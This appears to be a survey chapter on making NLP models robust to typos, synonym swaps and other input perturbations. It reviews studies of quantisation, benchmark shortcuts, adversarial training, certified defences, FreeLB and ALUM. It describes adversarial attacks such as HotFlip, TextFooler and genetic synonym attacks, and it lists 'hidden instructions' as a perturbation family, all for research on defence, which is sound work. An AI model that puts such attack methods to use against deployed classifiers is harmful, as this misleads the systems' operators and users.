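Many users run quantised models, which store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and five 4-bit versions of it on trivia questions altered with 15 kinds of character and word edits. The 4-bit versions had accuracy close to the original's. In several of them, uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably than in the original.

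Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantisation improves robustness, but the evidence is stronger for better uncertainty estimates than for better accuracy. The practical reason to use 4 bits is to save memory, since a 16-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up as much memory as a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. For a given amount of memory, 4-bit models had the highest accuracy on perturbed questions, while most 2-bit models did much worse.

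### How perturbations spread through a model

Accuracy doesn't measure what an edit changes inside the model. Chan and colleagues, whose comparison of HotFlip with random tokens is in the opening section, applied six kinds of random perturbation to 300 Wikipedia passages. They measured the effects on the output, the internal vectors and individual components. The table shows the effects on the output of the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%. Output divergence is the edit distance between the texts the model generates from the clean and perturbed passages, divided by the length of the longer text.

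| Perturbation | Output divergence | Loss (3.92 on clean text) |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens raised the loss most. The loss can even fall as the damage increases. It dropped from 7.21 to 6.73 when the share of random characters rose from 30% to 50%, probably because the text broke into many short tokens that are easier to predict. A tester who used only the loss would conclude that the more damaged text was easier to handle.

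Chan and colleagues compared internal vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same geometry, apart from rotation and scale. Similarity to the clean text was lowest for character edits and typos, and stayed fairly high for shuffling. The low similarity for typos is partly due to misalignment, because a typo that splits a word moves every later token along by one position, and CKA then compares vectors for different words.

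They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the vectors, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. At higher perturbation rates, random tokens raised this number most, while character edits and typos lowered it in the early layers.

The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Chan and colleagues ran the model on a perturbed passage, replaced one head's output with its output on the clean passage, and measured how much of the damage this undid. It undid more for heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to. When the perturbation was random tokens and the damage was measured by the loss, the rank correlation between copying and recovery was 0.76, and accounting for each head's layer and strength barely lowered it. Copying heads may matter for other reasons, so the correlation does not show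 that copying itself causes the recovery.

In the smallest GPT-2, HotFlip changed the internal vectors more than random substitution at the same positions did, lowering CKA further and raising the intrinsic dimension more. Both methods keep the number of tokens fixed, so misalignment can't explain the gap. HotFlip's output divergence was also higher, at 0.64 against 0.57, and it was higher in all six models. Chan and colleagues compared internal vectors only in the smallest model.

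Zhu and colleagues ran a related experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with mathematics problems. Restoring the clean attention pattern while leaving the damaged tokens in place lowered accuracy further. Restoring the clean token embeddings recovered 56% of the lost accuracy. Restoring both recovered 71%, which is unsurprising because this gives the model back much of the clean input. With 100 problems, the interval around the 71% estimate runs from 41% to 103%.

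### When stable accuracy reveals a weak benchmark

A model passes the tests above if it gives the same answer after a harmless edit. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used harmful edits, such as deleting every noun or shuffling the words. The sentiment of a film review can still be clear after such an edit, since "The was slow but surprisingly good" is still positive. But in MNLI, where the task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, earlier studies found that people often couldn't label the edited examples. A model that still labels them correctly must be using something other than the intended reasoning.

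They report the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps when its inputs are perturbed. OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8% on MNLI and 73.3% with the nouns removed. Random guessing among the three labels gives 33.3%, so the model kept (73.3 − 33.3)/(90.8 − 33.3), or about 70%, of its above-chance performance.

Damaged text can also push a model towards one label. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items and seemed to keep only 22% of its performance. Where a model's probabilities were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before choosing an answer. The correction raised the share of performance that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept to 49%.

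The next table shows the share that each model kept without nouns. ANLI is a similar dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, so it has fewer accidental clues. The last two columns cover new items.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New, in MNLI's style | New, without known cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
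| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

Shuffling the words gave a similar contrast. OLMo 3 32B kept 52% on MNLI and 2% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI, but it was tested on just 400 items per task.

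Memorisation could explain the high figures for MNLI, which is old and widely copied. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the second sentences for 168 items in MNLI's style and for 148 items under instructions to avoid MNLI's known cues. The other 52 items paired sentences from different versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers.

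None of the models could have memorised these items, yet all eight kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style than on those without cues. The advantage reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, an edit tested on seven of the models. That edit removes words such as "not" and "never", which often appear in MNLI's contradictions. Among the new items, 39% of the contradictions in MNLI's style contained a negation, while none of those without cues did.

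The public training data for an earlier OLMo model also did not support memorisation as an explanation for the stability. It contained the first sentences or passages of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's, although the models were much less stable on ANLI. The new test has weaknesses, since one volunteer labelled most items and the second sentences without cues were longer. But all eight models showed the same difference, which is good evidence that MNLI's cues account for much of the stability.

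The models don't rely only on such shortcuts, since they correctly answered at least 93% of the undamaged items that had no cues. MNLI can't distinguish a model that draws the inference from one that reacts to "not", so high accuracy on its damaged items reflects a fault in the benchmark.

Stability can have other causes too. On yes/no questions about biomedical papers, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance when all the evidence was removed, most likely because they had already learned the answers in training.

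### A shared catalogue of perturbations

Two studies that report results for "typos" may have made quite different edits. Tran released *perturber* in October 2026 to fix this. It gives each of its 68 perturbations a name, settings and a standard implementation. The same text, settings and random seed always produce the same output, except for rewrites that call a language model. Ten further options run Brittlebench's own code, so testers can reproduce its edits.

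The table compares the 11 families with the older levels.

| *perturber* family | Typical change | Closest older level |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | None |
| Word level | Typos, synonyms, dropped stop words | Character and word |
| Character | Look-alike letters, capitals, missing vowels | Character |
| Normalisation | "e.g." becomes "for example" | Character and word |
| Formatting | Line breaks, list markers | None |
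| Padding | Quotation marks or spaces at both ends | None |
| Schema | Reordered fields in a required output format | None |
| Context | An added emotional phrase | Sentence |
| Paraphrasing | New wording, grammar or tone | Sentence |
| Reasoning | Reordered premises, double negatives | Sentence |
| Adversarial | Hidden instructions | Sentence |

Formatting, padding and schema changes matter more now that models read whole prompts and produce structured output. The catalogue's labels can mislead readers who know the older terms, because it puts typos at the word level and its "adversarial" family contains hidden instructions rather than edits found by search. *perturber* doesn't search for a model's weak points, so it complements tools that do, such as TextAttack.

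Tran used only six input texts to check whether the edits preserve meaning. A language model judged the meaning unchanged in every formatting, normalisation and padding case, but in only 74% of word-level cases. Sharing the code makes an edit repeatable, but testers still have to check that the edit is fair for their benchmark. Accuracy drops from two studies that use the same edit are comparable only if the studies also use the same questions, prompt template and scoring rule.

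## Training on perturbed text

Training a model on perturbed text can make it misread typos and synonyms less often. The set of allowed perturbations of a text, A(x), is far too large to train on in full, so methods differ in how much of it they cover. Random edits cover a small sample of this set, attack examples add some of the most harmful perturbations, and the most thorough methods account for all allowed substitutions at once. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) found in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that most defences rely on some form of adversarial training.

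### Random spelling noise

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained a model that reads characters to translate German, French and Czech into English. In the training data, each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance each of a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. They drew new errors in every epoch (a full pass through the data), so the model saw the same sentence with many different misspellings.

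The test used real spelling mistakes, collected from Wikipedia's edit history and from corrected Czech essays. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure the overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | Misspelt words in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 9.72% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| German | 39.36% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
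| French | None | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 53.74% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | None | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| Czech | 24.53% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

At the highest error rates, training with noise recovered half the lost score for German and about a fifth for Czech. It changed the scores on clean text by less than one point. The benefit depends on how common errors are. With only 2.44% of German words misspelt, the gain was 0.22 points.

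Belinkov and Bisk had earlier trained models on synthetic noise in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017), but it did not help with natural errors. Karpukhin and colleagues think their own results differ because the earlier noise had no deletions or insertions. When they left deletions out of their training noise, their German score at the highest error rate fell from 23.34 to 14.96, while leaving out swaps lowered it only to 23.07. Deletions and insertions shift the later letters of a word, so the model has to learn to recognise words despite the shift.

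The same training did not clearly help with Reddit posts. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 in the other direction. Reddit users write "catho" for "catholique", which is an abbreviation rather than a typo. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) improved translation of the same Reddit data by using noise that imitated social media text. Synthetic noise therefore has to resemble the errors in the text that the model will process.

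### Training on attack examples

Random edits seldom include the ones that harm a model most, so a developer who expects deliberate attacks can train on the output of an attack. The simplest way is to attack the finished model once, add the resulting texts to the training data with their original labels, and train again. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) calls this adversarial retraining. But the examples target the old model, and the retrained one may fail on different texts. For example, Jia and Liang retrained the reading model on distracting sentences, and it failed again when the distractor came at the start of the paragraph.

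Adversarial training generates new perturbed examples as the model changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues estimate that it takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training, so developers usually have to train against a weaker attack than an attacker could use later.

Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with HotFlip, their gradient-based attack, on the character-level news classifier described earlier. They flipped 20% of the characters in each training text. For comparison, they trained one model on random character changes and another with noise added to its character embeddings, a method adapted from Miyato and colleagues. They then attacked each model with HotFlip.

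| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits raised accuracy under attack from about 2% to nearly 30%, and it also gave the lowest error on clean text. Training on random changes barely helped, although it had been enough to handle natural typos in translation.

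The test attack still succeeds on more than two thirds of the items because it is stronger than the training attack. To save time, the training attack computed one gradient and made all the most promising flips at once. For the 39-character film review, that would be about eight flips, all chosen using the gradient at the original text. The test attack used beam search and computed a new gradient after every flip, so it could find combinations of flips that didn't appear in training. Both attacks used only flips, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against insertions or deletions.

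### Training on whole regions of synonyms

For word substitutions, a developer can list the synonyms of each word in advance and train on a region of embedding space that contains them all, instead of picking one synonym at a time. The smallest convex region that contains them is their convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the synonyms' embeddings, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

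In the three-token example from the section on embedding space, "good" is at (0.8, 0.3), "fine" at (0.7, 0.5) and "decent" at (0.3, 0.1). Their convex hull is the triangle with these points as its corners. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weighted average is (0.67, 0.32), which is inside the triangle.

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compares the hull with two looser shapes. In this example, the hull is a triangle with an area of 0.06. The smallest upright box around the three words has an area of 0.20, and a ball around "good" that reaches "decent" has an area of 0.91. Points in the extra space are not mixtures of the allowed words, so training on them makes the task harder for no benefit. The extra space grows quickly in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

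Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, trains on points from these hulls as follows:

1. For each word, it draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. A setting controls whether the average usually lies close to one word or near the middle.
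2. It adjusts the weights in several gradient steps that raise the loss, and trains on the points it passes through.
3. When the trained model is in use, it draws 16 random versions of the input and averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones.

The training hull also includes synonyms of synonyms. If an attacker has already replaced "good" with "decent", the third step samples around "decent", whose synonyms may include words that are not on the list for "good". Accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack fell from 75.4% to 30.4% without the synonyms of synonyms, and to 40.8% without the gradient steps.

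The next table gives Zhou and colleagues' results for an LSTM on IMDB. The method in the random synonyms row also averages predictions over random replacements. The next subsection explains interval bounds.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PWWS | Under the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Random synonyms | 89.7% | 37.7% | 8.1% |
| Attack examples | 85.6% | 35.4% | 32.0% |
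| Interval bounds | 76.8% | 72.2% | 64.3% |
| DNE | 88.2% | 82.3% | 77.2% |

Dong and colleagues' method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), searches the same kind of hull with gradients but penalises mixtures. The penalty is proportional to the entropy of the weights,

H(w) = −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ

which is 0 when one word has all the weight and 1.03 for the mixture of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search therefore tends to end near a real word. On IMDB, this raised a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. ASCC then trains the model to give the right answer on the clean text and nearly the same probabilities on the perturbed one.

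An LSTM trained this way had 82.5% clean accuracy. Under a genetic attack with no language-model filter, its accuracy was 76.7%, close to DNE's 77.2%. The PWWS results in the two papers are not comparable. One paper reports 72.2% for an LSTM trained with interval bounds and the other reports 59.6%, so the tests must have differed.

Much of ASCC's protection comes from its embeddings, because training adjusts the embeddings of all of a word's synonyms together. When Dong and colleagues froze these embeddings and trained an LSTM on them in the ordinary way, it kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings.

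Training on perturbed text can greatly reduce larger models' accuracy on clean text. On IMDB, ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

### Proving that no listed substitution works

DNE and ASCC search the hull for points that raise the model's loss, but they may miss the worst one. Certified methods prove that no substitution on the list can change the predicted label of a given text.

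**Interval bounds.** Jia and colleagues put the upright box around each word's synonyms and compute how far the model's output can move while the inputs stay in their boxes. In the example, the first number of the embedding, a, lies between 0.3 and 0.8, and the second, b, between 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose a single linear layer computes the score

z = 2a − b − 0.2

and the review counts as positive if z is above 0. The lowest possible score uses the lower end for a, which has a positive weight, and the upper end for b, which has a negative one. The highest possible score uses the opposite ends:

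lowest z = 2(0.3) − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.1

highest z = 2(0.8) − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.3

The real scores are 1.1 for "good", 0.7 for "fine" and 0.3 for "decent", so no substitution changes the label. The bound still can't prove this, because the box includes the point (0.3, 0.5), which combines the first number from "decent" with the second from "fine".

Training can tighten the bound. Jia and colleagues minimise

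(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss

where κ is between 0 and 1. If training changes the weight of b from −1 to −0.5, the lowest score becomes 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.15, and the proof succeeds. They start with very small boxes and enlarge them during training, because the full boxes are hard to learn from at first.

In a deeper network, the interval for z becomes an input to the next layer. One pass through the network covers every combination of substitutions in the text. Models trained this way had 75% accuracy under attack on both IMDB and SNLI. Ordinary training gave 8% on IMDB and 41% on SNLI, and data augmentation gave 35% and 71%. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same technique to both character and synonym substitutions.

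Interval bound propagation treats each layer's inputs as if they could vary independently, so the intervals become looser with each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

**Randomised smoothing.** *SAFER* needs only the model's outputs, so it also works with BERT. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in them with a random choice from that word's "perturbation set" (up to 100 words linked to the original by chains of synonyms), and takes a vote among the model's answers.

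An attacker who replaces "good" with "decent" changes the set from which SAFER draws. If the two sets share 95% of their words, at most 5% of the draws need to differ. For a whole text, let q be the smallest overlap for each word. The attack can then change any label's share of the vote by at most

Q = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The winning label loses at most Q and its rival gains at most Q, so the result is safe if the winner leads by more than 2Q. Suppose the overlaps in the film review are 0.95 for "good", 0.96 for "surprisingly" and 1 for the other words. Q is then 0.088, and a vote of 90% to 10% is safe because the lead of 0.80 exceeds 2Q, which is 0.176.

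A 200-word review with an overlap of 0.99 for every word would have a Q of 0.87, and no lead could be large enough. SAFER works on long reviews because many overlaps are exactly 1. This happens when a word's entire chain of synonyms fits within the limit, because all the words in the chain then share one set.

Larger sets overlap more but contain more unrelated words. On IMDB, a convolutional network with sets of up to 20 words had 88.47% clean accuracy and 65.58% certified accuracy, the share of texts whose label is both correct and proven. A limit of 100 words gave 88.09% and 81.16%, and a limit of 1,000 gave 67.54% and 65.13%. BERT reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB, but SAFER's best reported figure on Amazon reviews is 24.92%. Because the vote uses a sample, each proof has a small chance of error, which the user sets in advance, for example at 1%.

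**Random masking.** RanMASK also takes a vote, but it hides random words instead of replacing them. A changed word can affect only the votes in which it is visible. If each copy of the seven-word film review shows two words, any one word is visible in 2/7, or 29%, of the copies. One replacement can therefore reduce a lead by at most 57 percentage points, whatever the new word is. Two replacements could affect 52% of the copies, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. The method suits longer texts, where a model can still recognise the topic with most of the words hidden.

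These guarantees depend on different assumptions about the attacker.

| Method | What the proof covers | Assumption about the synonym list |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Every combination of listed substitutes | The attacker uses only words on the defender's list |
| SAFER | Every combination of listed substitutes | As above; if one word is a synonym of another, the reverse also holds |
| RanMASK | Any replacement of up to a fixed number of words | None |
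| DNE and ASCC | No proof | Training covers only the listed words |

SAFER's 87.35% is therefore a minimum only for attacks that only use synonyms from its list. The proof does not cover even a single typo or unlisted synonym. Interval bounds have the same limit. When Li and colleagues compared defences, they gave the attacker and the defender synonym lists built from different word vectors, which is closer to what a deployed model would face.

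### Does training on one kind of edit help against another?

Training on misspellings would save time if it also protected against synonym attacks, which are slower to run than character attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They trained it for one epoch on clean text and four on examples from either DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, or TextFooler, which replaces them with synonyms. The table shows accuracy under two synonym attacks.

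| Dataset | Test attack | Ordinary training | DeepWordBug examples | TextFooler examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| AG's News | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| AG's News | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

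Training on misspellings helped in every case, but it gave only 12–31% of the gain from training on TextFooler examples when the test attack was TextFooler, and 36–56% when it was PWWS. Extending the training on misspellings to 20 epochs did not close the gap. Inside the model, DeepWordBug and TextFooler moved texts in similar directions, but DeepWordBug's examples were closer together, so they probably did not cover all of the region that TextFooler reaches.

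Dyrmishi and colleagues call the synonym attacks realistic, but raters in the study by Morris and colleagues found that many of TextFooler's edits changed the meaning of the text. Some of the training examples may therefore have had wrong labels, and some of the measured robustness may consist of predictions that stayed the same when they should have changed.

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on code-writing models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They perturbed the task descriptions in about 30,000 training examples using nine methods. Three worked on characters (typos, swapped letters and changed capitals), three on words (inserted synonyms, substituted synonyms and changed word endings), and three on sentences (back-translation, past tense and future tense).

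The models solved an average of 6.2% of perturbed HumanEval programming problems before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean examples raised this to 26.3%, and fine-tuning on perturbed examples to 26.8%, so almost all of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. On clean problems, the models trained on perturbed examples solved 29.9%, compared with 30.9% for those trained on clean examples.

The results for one small model, StarCoderBase-1B, show how training at each level carried over to the others.

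| Test problems | Clean training | Character | Word | Sentence | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Character edits | 14.3% | 15.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word edits | 18.4% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Sentence edits | 18.9% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% |

Mixed training came first or second on all three kinds of edit. Training only on word edits led to a lower score on word edits than training on clean text. Liu and colleagues still rate training on word edits as robust because they measure the relative drop from clean to perturbed problems, which was only 3.5%. The drop was small because the score on clean problems had already fallen to 17.1%. With 161 problems, differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

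### Choosing the training data and the final test

Which edits to mix into the training data depends on who will perturb the input. For ordinary typing errors, Karpukhin and colleagues' four operations are a good start, as long as they include deletions and insertions. A filter that faces deliberate attacks needs to be trained on examples from an attack on the current model, or with a method that covers all the listed synonyms. If the input is unpredictable, mixing edits from several levels is safer, because training on one level protects unevenly against the others.

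Liu and colleagues found the best balance between protection and accuracy when 50–70% of the training examples were perturbed. Less than 30% gave weaker protection, and 90% or more lowered accuracy. Doubling the training set from 30,000 to 60,000 examples helped most models, but tripling it added little further benefit. These figures come from small code models, so a developer should treat them as a starting point and try a few proportions. One run should use the same amount of data, all of it clean, because otherwise the benefit of extra training can be mistaken for a benefit of the perturbations. It is also worth having people check the labels of a sample of the perturbed texts before training.

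The final test should use an attack that played no part in training or in choosing the settings. Another attack of the same kind may be too easy, since training DistilBERT against TextFooler also protected it against PWWS. An attack with a weak search can also be misleading. When Zhou and colleagues trained BERT on random synonyms for SNLI, its accuracy under PWWS was 72.7%, compared with 71.7% for DNE, but under the genetic attack it was 27.0%, compared with 61.6% for DNE. Testing only with PWWS would have led a developer to pick the wrong method. The held-out attack should search harder than the training attack and use a different synonym list, and a separate test should use a kind of edit that the training left out.

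## Training classifiers with embedding perturbations

Before training on attack examples or regions of synonyms, a developer has to decide which edits to allow. Training on embedding perturbations requires choosing only a radius, because the developer can compute the perturbation directly from the gradient of the loss. Researchers first used this method to raise accuracy on ordinary text, and only later tested whether it also protects classifiers against attacks.

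### Adversarial and virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the method from images to text. Their classifier was an LSTM that they had first trained as a language model. For a text with embeddings s and correct label y, they compute the perturbation

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

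This is the single gradient step from the section on embedding space. The minus sign appears because g is the gradient of the log probability, which falls as the loss rises. They then train the model on the clean and perturbed versions together, minimising the average over labelled texts of

−log p(y | s) − log p(y | s + r)

A model could reduce the effect of perturbations of a fixed length ε merely by making its embeddings longer. If every embedding became 100 times as long and the next layer's weights 100 times smaller, the outputs would stay the same, but a perturbation of length ε would have only a hundredth of its former effect. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalise the embeddings by subtracting the average embedding and dividing by the standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency in the training texts.

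The formula for r requires the correct label. Virtual adversarial training replaces this label with the model's own prediction on the clean text, so it also works on texts that nobody has labelled. It adds the loss

KL( p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r) )

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) measures how far the prediction q is from the prediction p, and r is the perturbation within the radius that makes this divergence largest. Suppose the model gives the film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the perturbation lowers this to 0.80. The adversarial loss is −log 0.80 = 0.22. The virtual loss is 0.90 log(0.90/0.80) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.20) = 0.04. A model that gave every review a probability of 0.50 would have a virtual loss of zero, so training still needs some labelled texts and the ordinary loss.

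The gradient at zero perturbation can't be used to find r, because the two predictions are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, add a tiny random vector first and compute the gradient at that point. This amounts to one round of power iteration, a standard way to find the direction in which a function curves most steeply. More rounds would improve the estimate, but using four did not lower the error rate on an image dataset, which was 14.18% with one round and 14.25% with four. With one round, each update takes three backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

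The main test used IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 50,000 unlabelled ones. As a control, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow replaced the computed perturbations with random noise.

| Training | Reviews perturbed | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 7.39% |
| Random noise | Labelled | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | Labelled | 6.21% |
| Random noise | Labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
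| Virtual adversarial | Labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |

Noise helps less because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. An average IMDB review has 239 words, and each word's embedding has 256 numbers, for a total of about 61,000. A random vector's component along the gradient is typically 1/√61,000, or about 1/250, of the vector's length.

Adversarial training also changed the embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good". It fell to 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training. Training a model to give the same answer everywhere near "good" favours embeddings that place "bad" further away.

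Virtual adversarial training can also make a classifier less accurate. On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, with 9,596 labelled examples and nearly 8 million unlabelled texts, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the virtual loss outweighed the ordinary one, and that training therefore favoured stable predictions over correct ones. Adding the adversarial loss on labelled texts lowered the error rate to 16.6%.

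They did not propose the method as a defence, because an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

### FreeLB line by line

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches more thoroughly than a single gradient step, but each of its steps costs a forward and a backward pass, and PGD training throws away most of this work. The backward pass that gives the gradient for the embeddings can also give the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost, and PGD training uses the latter only at the final point. FreeLB, by Zhu and colleagues, uses it at every point. For each batch of texts, the algorithm does the following:

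1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ₀. Each entry is uniform between −ε and ε, divided by the square root of the number of entries.
2. Set the accumulated parameter gradient to zero.
3. Run the model forward and backward on X + δ₀. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to the total.
4. Use the embedding gradient from the same pass to take a step of length α that raises the loss, and project the result back within the radius.
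5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from the new perturbation until there have been K passes.
6. Update the parameters once, using the accumulated gradient.

The two objectives differ in what they average. PGD training solves

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(X + δ, y) ]

whereas FreeLB approximately solves

minimise over θ: E [ (1/K) Σₜ max over δₜ ∈ Iₜ of L(X + δₜ, y) ], for t = 0 to K − 1

Here Iₜ contains the perturbations within αt of the starting point and within the radius. FreeLB (short for "free large-batch") therefore trains on mild and severe perturbations of the same text, as if the batch were K times larger.

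To see this with numbers, take a model that reads only the word "good", with embedding (a, b) = (0.8, 0.3), and computes the score w₁a + w₂b. The probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and the weights are currently 2 and −1. With K = 3, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06, the three passes might go like this:

| Pass | Perturbation | Loss | Gradient for (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.020, 0.030), random | 0.239 | (−0.174, −0.070) |
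| 2 | (−0.034, 0.057) | 0.269 | (−0.181, −0.084) |
| 3 | (−0.072, 0.069), after projection | 0.291 | (−0.184, −0.093) |

The average gradient is (−0.180, −0.082). With a learning rate of 0.1, the single update changes the weights to 2.018 and −0.992. PGD training would take a third step, to a point where the loss is 0.292, and use only the gradient there, which requires a fourth pass. In general, PGD training needs K passes to find the perturbation and one more to compute the parameter gradient, FreeLB needs K, and ordinary training needs one.

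An earlier method, FreeAT, saves more computation by updating the parameters after every step. But each perturbation is then slightly out of date, because it was computed for the previous parameters.

Dropout causes a similar problem. During fine-tuning of models such as RoBERTa, dropout switches off a random selection of the model's internal units in each pass, which helps prevent overfitting. If this selection, called the mask, changes between passes, each step improves the perturbation for a slightly different network. FreeLB therefore keeps one mask for all K passes on a batch. Zhu and colleagues tested this on three small tasks and reported the median of five runs.

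| Task | Ordinary training | FreeLB, new mask each pass | FreeLB, fixed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.61 | 87.14 | 88.13 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 67.57 | 69.31 | 71.12 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 90.69 | 90.93 | 91.42 |

The fixed mask accounts for 39–67% of FreeLB's gain on these tasks, although scores on RTE and CoLA varied by about a point between runs.

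Zhu and colleagues say they aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The RoBERTa result came from an ensemble of seven models per task. In single-model tests of RoBERTa, the gain was 3.6 points on CoLA, which has 8,500 training examples, but only 0.4 on MNLI, which has 393,000. This suggests FreeLB helps most where a model would otherwise overfit.

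The models' loss also became less sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. On MRPC, the largest rise in loss that PGD found near each text had a median of 0.0102 after ordinary training, 0.0057 after PGD training and 0.0036 after FreeLB. None of these tests included a text attack.

### Perturbing embeddings during pre-training

FreeLB applies only when a pretrained model is fine-tuned for a task. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, perturbed embeddings during pre-training as well, with a method called ALUM. It adds the virtual adversarial loss to the usual one:

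L(X, y) + α · max over δ of L(X + δ, f(X))

Here f(X) is the model's prediction on the clean text, and α is a weight rather than a step size. In pre-training, BERT learns to fill in hidden words, and often several words would fit. If the hidden word in "The film was slow but surprisingly ___" is "good", "decent" also fits. The virtual loss measures only how much the prediction changes under perturbation, so it doesn't penalise the model for giving some probability to "decent". Liu and colleagues found that α = 10 worked well in pre-training, compared with α = 1 in fine-tuning.

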